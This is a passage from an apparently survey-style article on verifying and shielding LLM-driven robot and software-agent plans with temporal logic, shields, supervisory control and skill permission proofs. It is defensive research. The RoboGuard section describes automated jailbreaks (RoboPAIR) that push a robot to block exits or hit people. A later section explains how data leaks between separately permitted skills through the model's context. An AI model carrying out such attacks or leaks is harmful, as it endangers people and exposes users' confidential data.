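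One of the farmers asked for a row of 300 feet in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions, but Zuzuárregui and Carpin report that it can still send the robot out of the field, which may be dangerous. They count a mission with a 300-foot row as a success in all five runs. The check could not catch the problem because the mission and the formula came from the same request, which didn't mention the boundary. Comparing two readings of a request can expose a misreading, but it can't add a rule missing from the request. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

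#### Rules about distance and time

Some rules concern measured quantities, such as "reach every goal within 30 seconds". *T^3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) expresses them in signal temporal logic, which gives each path a robustness score as well as a verdict. For the rule "stay at least 1 metre from the wall", the score is the smallest distance along the path minus 1 metre. A path that comes within 0.7 metres scores −0.3, and a negative score means the path breaks the rule. In this system, a language model chooses the waypoints, then the times, and then a motion controller. The system checks each result and sends it back for revision if it fails.

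On 1,000 test instructions in simple two-dimensional simulations, the newer system's success rate was 30 to 40% better than that of an earlier system, AutoTAMP. AutoTAMP has a language model translate the request into a formula and then computes a path from it, and most of its failures came from the translation. The comparison favors the newer system because people had checked the formulas it used. The program scores the waypoints directly but tests the controller only on a library of sample cases, which doesn't prove that the controller will work in other cases.

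### When a language model does part of the checking

A model checker's verdict is a proof about the formal model it receives. Yang and colleagues produce this model with a fixed program that anyone can inspect. In VeriPlan, GPT-4 produces it, so GPT-4 is part of the trusted base even though it doesn't do the checking.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how well this kind of translation works. They took valid and invalid plans, written in English, from PlanBench. A language model translated each plan into a formal model and its goal into a formula, and a model checker decided whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, they also asked the language model to judge each plan directly.

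| Method | No verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 translates, model checker decides | 6.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 decides | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o translates, model checker decides | 34.6% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o decides | 0% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The scores leave out plans that received no verdict because the translation had errors. If we count those as refusals, the method accepted about 87% of the valid plans with GPT-5's translations.

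The F1 of 96.3% is good evidence that GPT-5 can write usable formal models of short puzzles from a single example. It doesn't guarantee any particular plan, because a proof about a wrong translation proves nothing about the plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. GPT-5 alone also made fewer mistakes than it did with the formal step, in about a third of the time. PlanBench's puzzles have exact formal descriptions, so an ordinary validator could have judged these plans without a language model. Translation would be most useful for tasks that have no such description, and the study doesn't show how well it works there.

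Precision also depends on how many of the proposed plans are valid. Let g be that share, a the chance that the checker accepts a valid plan, and e the chance that it accepts an invalid one. Then

share of accepted plans that are invalid = (1 − g)e / (ga + (1 − g)e).

In the GPT-5 study, e is about 0.7% for plans that received a verdict, and a is 93.3%. More than half of the plans were valid, so only 0.6% of the accepted ones were invalid. If only 5% of the plans were valid, as might happen with a weak orchestrator or a very hard task, about 13% of the accepted plans would be invalid. Retrying until a plan passes doesn't reduce the share of accepted plans that are invalid if the attempts are independent. With an exact checker, e is zero, so no accepted plan is invalid, whichever orchestrator is used.

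Even this calculation assumes that the invalid plans resemble those in the test. A model trained on plans that passed the checker, as in Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning, may learn to produce the invalid plans that the checker misses. An exact checker avoids this problem because it misses no invalid plans.

Some systems call it "verification" when a language model makes the whole judgement. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a language model translates a household task into temporal logic, but no program tests the plan against the formula. The model reads the plan through a sliding window of nearby actions and suggests changes, with the formula's terms in its prompt as a hint. The best F1 for this review was 0.65. Removing the translation into logic barely affected the results, with ordering errors per plan rising from 9.5 to 9.8, while removing the review raised them to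 16.5. A sliding window would also miss a violation of the hygiene rule if the robot collected waste early in a long plan and entered the pharmacy near the end.

### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check means that the plan reaches its goal and keeps the rules if every skill behaves as its description states. If "go to the pharmacy" uses two units of battery whenever a corridor is closed, but its description says one, the robot may run out of charge even though the proof is correct. If the skills have only probability bounds, the failure budget still applies to a valid plan.

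Branches and loops make a plan take more computation to check. A plan with ten yes-or-no tests in a row can run in 1,024 different ways. Model checkers avoid much of this work by merging runs that reach the same point with the same facts, but the number of combinations of facts can be huge. The hospital robot with a battery scale from 0 to 100, three places and one yes-or-no fact about waste has 606 combinations at each point in its program. If the program also records which of 20 beds the robot has visited, there are about 635 million. No algorithm can answer every such question about programs in an unrestricted language, which is one reason to restrict the language. Yang and colleagues' converter accepts only the program structures for which it has rules.

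A plan may also depend on facts that aren't known before it runs. A robot in an unfamiliar house can't check in advance whether it can reach the far side of a closed door. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that handles this by checking a program in stages. A language model writes the program in a small robot language with commands such as "goto" and "grasp". A compiler first rejects programs that misuse the language, for instance by navigating before the mapping software has started. VeBot then checks the program against the current map, up to the first command whose safety it can't determine. The robot runs the checked part and updates its map, and the check continues from there. If the next target lies in an unmapped area, the robot goes to the nearest point known to be reachable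 and looks again.

With five language models, VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated household tasks, while none of three earlier methods exceeded 60%. On a real robot, it completed 12 of 15 tasks with the smallest model, Qwen-8B, and 14 with GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues count a task as successful if its program runs without errors or runtime failures, a weaker standard than doing what the user asked. VeBot does not yet repeat a check when something changes unexpectedly during a checked stage, such as when a person moves a chair into the robot's path.

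When something goes wrong and the orchestrator writes a new plan, the old check doesn't cover it. The new check has to account for what the robot has already done as well as where it is. Suppose the robot has collected waste on the ward, finds its way to the dock blocked, and receives the new plan "go to the pharmacy and deliver medicine". A checker that starts afresh will accept this plan, because taken alone it contains no waste collection and so keeps the hygiene rule, but a checker that carries over the automaton's state from the earlier part of the run will reject it. An orchestrator that picks one skill at a time writes a new one-skill plan at every call, so it needs such a check before each skill.

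## Can the orchestrator be restricted at each step, whatever it proposes?

When an orchestrator picks one skill at a time, there is no complete plan to check. The check before each call must therefore establish that the robot will still be able to satisfy its safety properties after the call, whichever skills the orchestrator proposes later. A shield is a trusted filter that does this by blocking or replacing any proposed call that would violate a safety property or make a violation unavoidable. If the robot can act only through calls that the shield allows, the properties hold for every orchestrator, even a hostile one.

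An invariant set gives a similar guarantee, but only if every skill satisfies the rule from every allowed state, so the battery reserve and the record of waste collection had to go into the skills' contracts. A shield requires only that each state have at least one skill that keeps the robot safe, and it blocks the unsafe ones.

### Computing a shield

The computation needs a finite model that lists the possible results of each skill in each state. It has four steps:

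1. Start with the set W of all states that break no rule.
2. Delete from W each state in which every available skill could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In each state that remains, allow only the skills whose possible results all lie in W.

The procedure must stop, because there are only finitely many states to delete. Every remaining state has at least one allowed skill, and every allowed skill ends in W. A run that starts in W therefore stays there, however the orchestrator chooses among the allowed skills.

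Suppose the hospital robot must follow the rule "never at zero battery away from the dock". We assume its battery holds five units, charging fills it, and each move, delivery or waste collection uses one unit. We leave out waiting, because a real battery drains while the robot stands still. The model has 18 states, one for each combination of three places and six battery levels.

Step 1 leaves out the states where the robot is on the ward or at the pharmacy with an empty battery. The first pass then deletes the state with one unit at the pharmacy, because delivering medicine would empty the battery there and moving would bring the robot to the ward with an empty battery. The state with one unit on the ward stays in W, because the robot can return to the dock and arrive with zero, which the rule allows. The second pass deletes nothing, so the robot needs at least one unit on the ward and at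 least two at the pharmacy.

| Place | Battery | Allowed skills | Blocked, although the entry condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0 | charge | none |
| Dock | 1 | charge | go to the ward |
| Dock | 2–5 | charge, go to the ward | none |
| Ward | 1 | go to the dock | collect waste, go to the pharmacy |
| Ward | 2 | go to the dock, collect waste | go to the pharmacy |
| Ward | 3–5 | go to the dock, collect waste, go to the pharmacy | none |
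| Pharmacy | 2 | go to the ward | deliver medicine |
| Pharmacy | 3–5 | go to the ward, deliver medicine | none |

In the failed run, the robot left the dock with three units and reached the ward with two. A filter that checked only the next state would let it go on to the pharmacy, since being there with one unit breaks no rule. But both skills available at the pharmacy would break a rule, and the filter would detect this only after the robot arrived. The shield blocks the move to the pharmacy while the robot can still return to the dock. The robot can then charge and make the full delivery run, which ends at the dock with exactly zero units.

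In a larger building the algorithm has to look further ahead, because a room d moves from the dock requires d units. The first pass finds the states one step from failure, the next pass finds the states that lead only to those, and so on.

A shield is more lenient than a check of a whole delivery plan. It lets the robot leave the dock with four units, although a delivery run needs five. The robot can then reach the pharmacy with two units left, but the shield blocks the delivery, so the robot has to go home, safely but without delivering anything.

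For the hygiene rule, the model also needs the bit that records waste collection, and the shield blocks "go to the pharmacy" whenever that bit is set. The contract for the move doesn't need to mention waste. If the hospital moves the dock, an engineer recomputes the shield, and no contract has to include the battery reserve. The skills stay reusable because the rules that span several of them are kept in one place.

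### Supervisory control and shielding

The theory predates language models and was first applied to systems such as factories and computer networks. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) describes a process that generates events and a supervisor that restricts them. The supervisor can prevent some events but not others, and it can't force any event to happen. For example, it can stop a machine from starting a job, but not from breaking down halfway. The hospital robot's orchestrator corresponds to the process, and the shield to the supervisor. The shield can refuse a skill call, but it can't control which of the skill's possible results occurs.

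Ramadge and Wonham reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable set of event sequences within the legal ones. A set is controllable if no unpreventable event can lead out of it. A supervisor that permits this largest set is "maximally permissive", meaning it blocks an event only when every correct supervisor would have to.

If every state in each of two sets offers a skill that is certain to stay in that set, the union of the two sets has the same property, because a skill that stays inside one of them stays inside the union. There is therefore a largest such set, and the algorithm ends with it because it never deletes a state that belongs to any such set. If a more lenient shield allowed a call that this one blocks, the robot could end up in a state from which no choice of skills is certain to keep the rule.

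The computation is practical for a small model but can be infeasible for a large one. Ramadge and Wonham note in their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, that the work grows polynomially with the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. In one of their examples, two users share a resource and each is idle, requesting it or using it, which gives nine combined states. Ten such users would have 59,049 combined states, and 20 would have about 3.5 billion.

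Engineers can reduce the problem by computing a separate shield for each rule, but such shields may conflict. Suppose a new rule bans the dock while the robot carries waste. On the ward with waste and one unit of charge, the battery shield allows only the move to the dock, and the new shield blocks it, so the robot has no move left even though each shield alone would leave it one. The engineer has to compute one shield for both rules or check the combined shields for such states. In *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, Brandin and Wonham (1994) extended the theory to systems with timing and found that maximally permissive supervisors exist there too.

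*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. It treats safety as a game in which the environment picks an observation, the agent picks an action, and the agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The set W contains the positions from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, users draw up to 1 litre per second, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve may close again, so opening it at 94 might fill the tank. A filter that reacted only when the tank was nearly full would act too late to prevent this.

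The model of the environment can be much coarser than the environment, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. The tank game has 602 states, although the water level varies continuously. The battery shield needs only the robot's place and charge, so its 18 states are enough whether the ward has two beds or 200. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with events so far, in which allowing that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

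A shield can sit before the agent and supply a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. For a language model, the first arrangement means removing blocked skills from the menu at each step. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant actions made models' plans less safe, so a shorter menu might also improve the choices. The second arrangement works even if the model can't be changed and has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then runs the highest-ranked safe one.

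An agent trained behind a shield still needs the shield after training. If training rewards the agent for the safe action that replaced its unsafe one, the agent does not learn to stop proposing the unsafe one.

### The safety chip

Many developers put their rules in the language model's prompt, but it is doubtful that the model will keep following them over long sessions. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* cites evidence that models become less accurate as their input grows, and that their performance falls by 39% in conversations with many turns. An automaton applies a rule the same way at every call.

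*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) combines such an automaton with a language model that chooses a robot's actions one at a time. A person writes rules in English, a language model translates them into linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. Software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into one automaton. When the orchestrator proposes an action, a monitor predicts which propositions will be true afterwards and advances the automaton. The monitor determines whether the action would break a rule without using a language model, and blocks the action if it would. A language model then explains the violation in English, and the orchestrator tries again with the explanation in its prompt.

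The researchers tested the chip on 20 tasks in a simulated home, with GPT-4 as the orchestrator and one to five rules per task. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms. The other also covered objects, for example requiring the robot to close the fridge if it had opened it. A run is successful if it reaches the right end state and safe if it breaks no rule, so it can be one without the other.

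| Orchestrator | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Objects: success | Objects: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-4 with the chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The method should produce the 100% in the last row by construction, because the monitor had exact information from the simulator and correct formulas. The result in the row above is lower because some of the formulas were wrong, although the automaton enforced every formula it received.

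The researchers then ran two tasks with up to ten rules each on Spot, a four-legged robot. With all the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 followed them in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. The chip followed them in every run and completed 98% of the tasks. The researchers were testing only the choice of actions, so they assumed no mistranslation and no mechanical failure. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The chip aborted all three, while the other systems broke the rules. Newer models probably follow a prompt more closely than GPT-4, but the chip's guarantee doesn't depend on GPT-4.

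Not all of these rules are safety properties. The preprint *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) lists the ten rules for delivering a book to a bookshelf, and one of them requires the robot to go to the television after it puts the book there. No single action can violate that rule. The chip handles such rules by preventing the orchestrator from declaring the task finished until the automaton reaches an accepting state, which means no obligation is outstanding. It can't make the orchestrator go to the television, so the run might never end.

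### Masking the model's words

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then sampling one. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts this choice so that the model can't finish writing a forbidden step.

Wu and colleagues' system converts the user's command, including its goals and rules, into a Büchi automaton. Such an automaton accepts infinite traces that keep returning to an accepting state, but Wu and colleagues consider only finite plans, so a plan needs to reach an accepting state just once. Suppose the rule is "do not visit A before B", and the model has written "Goto". It gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. "Goto A" would lead to a state from which the automaton can never accept, so the system sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others, which raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16. The model then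 samples again and may write "Goto B". The process repeats at each step until the plan is complete.

The experiments used 500 tasks in each of two simulated domains, with one to five rules per task. A drone had to visit rooms in a building with three or four floors, and a robot arm had to move blocks from racks into boxes. The "safety rate" is the share of plans that satisfied the whole command, including its goals, so it is closer to the safe success rate than to the chip's measure.

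| Method | Drone: safety rate | Arm: safety rate | Drone: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s |
| Safety chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6% | 74.0% | 140.7 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 81.4% | 10.1 s |

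SELP had one advantage in this comparison, because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned its planner, Llama2-7b, on tens of thousands of example plans from the same domains, while the safety chip had no such training. With a planner tuned only on the other domain, SELP scored 86.6% and 87.2%, still well ahead of the chip on the arm tasks but only slightly ahead on the drone tasks.

A mask that removes every forbidden step still doesn't produce 100% success, partly because the model must first translate the command into logic. It does this by taking a vote over many candidate formulas, and even then 2% of the drone formulas and 4.8% of the arm formulas were wrong. A mask also can't make a weak planner finish its task. Without fine-tuning, the model completed only 84.6% of the drone tasks, even counting runs that broke the rules. Wu and colleagues counted runs that exceeded the time limit as failures.

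*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* criticises SELP for needing a formal specification for each task and for its short tests in simulation. Wu and colleagues also flew SELP's plans on a real drone, but report no success rates for those flights.

Neither the safety chip nor SELP computes the set W for the robot's surroundings. Both check whether the formula's automaton has a path from its current state to an accepting one, but not whether the robot can follow that path in its world. A run that has reached the pharmacy with one unit is not yet a bad prefix of the battery rule, so both systems would let the hospital robot strand itself. Their experiments were unlikely to expose this, because most of the rules concerned the order of visits or actions, and the robots could usually still comply after any permitted step. An engineer can prevent this by combining the automaton with a model of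 the skills, as in the shield computation.

*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) develops the masking approach. It builds on an earlier method, Ctrl-G, which does more than delete hopeless tokens. Ctrl-G gives each candidate token a weight of

P(token | text so far) × P(the finished text will satisfy the constraint | text so far, token).

A token that leaves little chance of a valid ending therefore becomes unlikely, even while it is still allowed. Computing that chance exactly for a language model takes too much computation, so Ctrl-G estimates it with a simpler probabilistic model and enforces the constraint with an automaton. *Meta-Ctrl* separates the spelling of an action, which may take several tokens, from the rules about which actions may follow one another. With it, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat every model on the leaderboard of a simulated household benchmark, including the 70-billion-parameter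 version and GPT-4o. The models it beat date from 2024, and the result concerns valid plans more than safety rules, but it suggests that restricting a small model can make it more useful.

### Rules that depend on the surroundings

With the chip and SELP, someone has to state each rule in terms of particular rooms and objects. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) starts from general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". Its system, RoboGuard, uses a second language model to write the specific rules from the general ones, a description of the robot's functions, and a map of the regions and objects the robot has detected. If the map contains a person and a doorway, the model might write G ¬goto(person) and a formula that requires the robot to leave the doorway after going there. This second model never sees the user's request, so a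 malicious user can't manipulate it directly.

RoboGuard then runs the orchestrator's plan through an automaton for the formulas. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the safety specification alone. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but their algorithm accepts or rejects the plan as a whole, so it also discards the harmless parts of a rejected plan.

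The tests of RoboGuard mainly used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. The orchestrator, based on GPT-4o, controlled a wheeled robot, and the attacks tried to make it do seven harmful things, such as block an emergency exit or collide with a person. Ten wordings of each request in three simulated environments gave 210 runs per attack. Plain requests rarely worked even without RoboGuard. RoboPAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt until the robot's model complies, succeeded in 92.3% of runs without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The latter rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and the map. All safe tasks still passed. On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in every attempt without RoboGuard and in none of 35 with it, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

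The check on the plan is exact, so the remaining failures come mostly from the formulas. When the second model wrote them without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and it reached 25.7% when the model's output was also made more random. RoboGuard's trusted base therefore includes a language model, though its job is narrower than the orchestrator's and it doesn't read the attacker's words.

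RoboGuard's protection also depends on the map. In one real test, the robot's task was to find a person and collide with them. At first the map showed nobody, so RoboGuard had no rule to apply and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a rule and blocked the approach. If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have generated the rule. The rule also only forbids choosing the person as a destination. The navigation skill and its contract must still ensure that the robot avoids people on its way elsewhere.

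*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from recorded behaviour. The recordings all show acceptable driving, so the method creates bad examples by altering them, for instance to make a car tailgate. A language model then guides a search for a formula in signal temporal logic that separates the original recordings from the altered ones. The search recovered rules such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles.

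Nukapotula and colleagues use the formula as a shield for a driving system based on the model Qwen2.5-VL. The shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action. If the chosen action would violate the formula and a pedestrian or vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action whose predicted path has the largest safety margin. On a simulated driving benchmark, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and all infractions from 20 to 7, while the driving score rose slightly. The four remaining collisions are unsurprising, because five steps may be too few and the action with the largest margin can still violate the formula if every alternative does too. They state that their guarantee is relative to the formula they extracted from the data.

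### What the guarantee requires

Like a plan check, a shield is only as good as its model of the skills. If the model allows for a closed corridor that makes a move between the ward and the pharmacy use two units instead of one, the shield enforces the rule whether or not the corridor is closed. But the robot then needs three units at the pharmacy, and so five on the ward before it may leave for the pharmacy. It never has more than four when it arrives on the ward from the dock, so the shield blocks every trip to the pharmacy. The robot would need a seven-unit battery to deliver the medicine.

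When an engineer can't list every possible result of a call, a bound on the probability of an unlisted result still limits the risk. If each call has a result outside the model with probability at most one in 10,000, whatever the current state, then a shielded run of 100 calls breaks the rule with probability at most 1%, because the bounds for each call add up. The shield's guarantee ends once such a result occurs, because in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the shield wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. Software can at least detect such an event and stop the robot.

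The shield also depends on accurate information about the current state. If the gauge may read one unit too high, it could show three units when the robot is on the ward with two, and the shield would let the robot go to the pharmacy. To prevent this, the shield can assume the lowest charge that fits the readings. It then counts a full battery as four units and blocks the delivery unless other evidence shows that the battery holds five. In the safety chip's tests, the simulator supplied the true state, and the researchers say that detecting every violation in advance depends on such perfect information.

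Some safe skill must always be available. The algorithm ensures this for every state in W, but not if the robot starts outside W, for example because somebody has carried it to the pharmacy with one unit of charge. If W is empty, no shield exists. Designers often add a skill such as "stop and call a person" so that something is always allowed. That may be enough for a wheeled robot, but a drone can't simply stop in the air. The model must also describe the fallback accurately. If we add a skill "wait" and model it as using no battery, the algorithm keeps the pharmacy with one unit of charge in W. The shield then lets the robot go there and wait forever, which satisfies the rule in the model even though the real battery will drain.

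A shield can enforce only safety properties. Under the logic alone, no call makes "eventually deliver the medicine" impossible to satisfy, so the algorithm removes no calls because of it. Supervisory control has a stronger requirement, which Ramadge and Wonham call nonblocking, that every permitted run can still be extended to a completed task. Suppose the task is to deliver medicine and return to the dock under the hygiene rule. Once the robot collects waste, the rule bars it from the pharmacy, so a nonblocking supervisor would block waste collection until the delivery is done. Delivery then always remains possible, but the orchestrator can still send the robot back and forth between the dock and the ward indefinitely and never deliver the medicine.

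## What changes when a skill is text that the language model itself carries out?

A shield needs a model that lists the possible results of every skill. Nobody can write such a list for many of the skills that software agents now use, because these skills are instructions that the language model reads and carries out. A typical skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which explains in ordinary prose what the skill is for and how to do it. The folder may also contain scripts that the language model runs when the instructions call for them. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor load these folders, and people share them through public registries.

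Suppose an office agent has a refund skill with instructions to look up the order, check that the customer bought the item within the last 30 days, and run a script that pays the money back. An engineer can verify the script, for instance by proving that it never pays more than the price of the order. But the 30-day rule exists only as a sentence in the instructions, so the agent follows the rule only if the model reads the date correctly and acts on it. The model also decides when the skill is finished.

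The orchestrator therefore helps carry out every skill as well as choosing between them. A contract for the refund skill would have to cover the skill's folder, the model, and all the other text in the model's context, which may include other skills' instructions. If a team tests the refund skill 300 times and then switches models, the results describe how the skill worked with the old model.

The same skills can lead to very different actions depending on the model. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models the same skills and the same request to download a program from the internet and run it. Haiku 4.5 issued both the download and run commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the ninth, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

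The engineer can move the 30-day rule into the script, which then looks up the date itself and refuses late refunds. The script's contract now covers the rule whatever the model does. This works for any rule that a program can test. But people often write skills as prose because the work needs judgement, such as deciding whether a complaint is reasonable, and the model still has to make those judgements.

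### Proving only that a skill stays within its permissions

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes to prove only that no run of a skill has an effect outside the permissions the skill declares, such as reading files, connecting to the internet or making payments. He separates the skill's scripts, which are ordinary programs, from the model, whose behaviour he doesn't try to analyse. He treats the model as an adversary that may request anything at any time, but can act only through typed calls that the agent's runtime (the software that carries out the calls) intercepts. If the proof succeeds, it holds for every model, just as the invariant sets hold for skills in any order.

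The first part of the method is static analysis, in which a program examines each script without running it. The analysis uses summaries in place of actual values, so a file path might become "anything in the cache folder". A command that opens a file for writing adds "write files" to the script's set of possible effects, and a command that fetches a web page adds "connect to the internet". If the script can build and execute new code, the analysis assumes it could do anything. The script passes if every possible effect is in D. In Metere's example, a skill for summarising web pages had declared internet access and file reading, but the analysis found that it also wrote to a cache. The operator then had to declare that permission or rewrite the script.

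Static analysis can't predict which calls the model will make, so the second part limits those calls. A single function carries out all of them, and it has the type

dispatch: {call e | permission(e) ∈ D} → result.

The function accepts only calls whose permission the skill has declared. Before the agent runs, a type checker can confirm that the runtime never passes an untested call to this function. The model chooses its calls later, so the runtime still has to test each one as it arrives and reject any whose permission the skill has not declared. Somebody also has to confirm that the model has no other route to the operating system.

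The third part is bounded model checking, which searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for one that changes something without a matching approved entry in the audit log. Each step uses one of the permissions in D or requests something outside it. With ten permissions and eight steps there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which a computer can search one by one. In sessions longer than the fixed length, the runtime compares the log with the actual changes at regular intervals.

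The developer packages the output of the three analyses in an evidence bundle, along with a signed statement that identifies the skill and the evidence files. When an agent loads the skill, its runtime verifies the signature and repeats the analyses. If somebody has altered the skill since the developer signed it, or a result doesn't reproduce, the runtime gives the skill a lower verification level. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program's supplier also provides a proof about it, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier.

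### How much of this is proved?

Metere states four theorems and gives a short proof sketch for each, but one of them doesn't follow from his definitions. He defines containment over everything in the trace, including calls that the runtime refused. A hostile model can therefore always violate containment by requesting a permission outside D, even if the runtime blocks the call. The argument works if the definition counts only effects that happen, which are also what matter for safety.

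The published software is weaker than the method in the paper. In the worked example, the established analysis tool Semgrep examines the script, and the solver Z3 searches sessions of 100 calls. By default, the software uses neither and searches scripts for text patterns instead. The theorem about scripts requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but a pattern for the Python command "os.remove", which deletes a file, doesn't match a script that assembles the command's name from two pieces of text.

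The software also replaces the solver with a program that tries the sequences one by one. That is feasible for 214 million sequences, but the worked example, with three permissions and 100 calls, has about 10⁶⁰. The software passes all 53 of its tests. Independent checks would still be valuable, because Metere's consulting firm publishes the software and the paper argues at length that organisations will pay more for audits and insurance if they don't adopt such methods.

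The greatest practical risk comes after a skill has passed, when the runtime stops asking a person to approve the skill's irreversible calls within D. The refund skill has permission to make payments, so the agent could refund the wrong customer without anyone checking first. Containment would stop the skill from deleting files, but it would not check whether each refund is right, which is mostly what a person approving refunds does.

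### Two permitted skills and one leak

Metere's method lets each skill use only its own permissions, so a skill that may only read files can't borrow another skill's permission to make payments. Metere therefore lists leakage between skills among the attacks that his method eliminates, but information can still pass between them. When the office agent leaks a confidential record, the first skill may read files and the second may use the internet. Both stay within their permissions, and the record passes from one to the other through the model's context.

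Metere also calculates that an adversary can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, or about 3.5 bits for ten permissions. But this bound covers only the information leaked by the choice of permission. The text of a message is an argument of the call, and it can contain the entire record.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that skills that caused almost no harm on their own often caused harm when an agent passed the output of one to another.

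#### How common are risky pairs?

Wang and colleagues looked for such pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They defined eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations of them, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. A program searched each skill's code and prose for text patterns that suggest a capability. It found a forbidden combination within 869 individual skills, which the researchers set aside. The other 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22%, the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

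This method produces many false alarms. For instance, it can count the phrase "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill handles credentials. The program's labels for reading files agreed with a language model's hardly more often than chance would predict.

The researchers therefore sampled 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each case, and a person made the final decision. After weighting each combination by how often it occurred, they estimated that 18.2% of the flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). A pair with several forbidden combinations can count as several cases. If each pair's cases are either all real or all false, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs carry a real risk.

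Only one person did the audit, and they saw the models' verdicts before deciding. They accepted the shared verdict in all 159 cases where the two models agreed, so their judgement affected only the other 41. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result. The estimate also depends heavily on the most common combination, reading files and sending data, which accounts for 43% of the flagged cases. The auditor judged two of its 20 sampled cases to be real, and two more would have raised the overall estimate to about 22%.

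Wang and colleagues propose checking for these combinations whenever a user installs a skill. The check takes less than a millisecond. But for a user who picks ten of the 651 skills at random, it would flag about ten of the 45 pairs on average, and perhaps two of those would be real risks. People who mostly see false warnings may start to approve every pair the check flags.

#### Does a risky pair change what the model does?

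A pair of skills can give an agent the means to do harm without making harm more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking six models from other companies to download a program from the internet and run it. They changed only the installed skills and ran each model three times per condition.

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 for one skill, 11 of 18 for the other |
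| Both skills from the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed and did not differ between the risky pair and an unrelated one, so the models were responding to the request rather than to the combination of skills. However, they could only answer in text, without tools, and the request openly asked for something dangerous. In the office agent's leak, by contrast, the user asks for something ordinary and the model combines the skills badly. The control therefore gives little evidence of how often that happens.

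### Rules for individual calls

Engineers can add rules that are more specific than permissions. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for such rules and an engine that enforces them between the model and its tools. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer that the agent is about to make.
- The check is a condition, such as "the recipient is not a family member".
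- The enforcement is the response, such as asking the user to approve the transfer.

The engine can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. The last option returns the decision to the unverified component. The engine applies its rules before each action, after each result, and when the agent marks the task as finished. These checks add only milliseconds.

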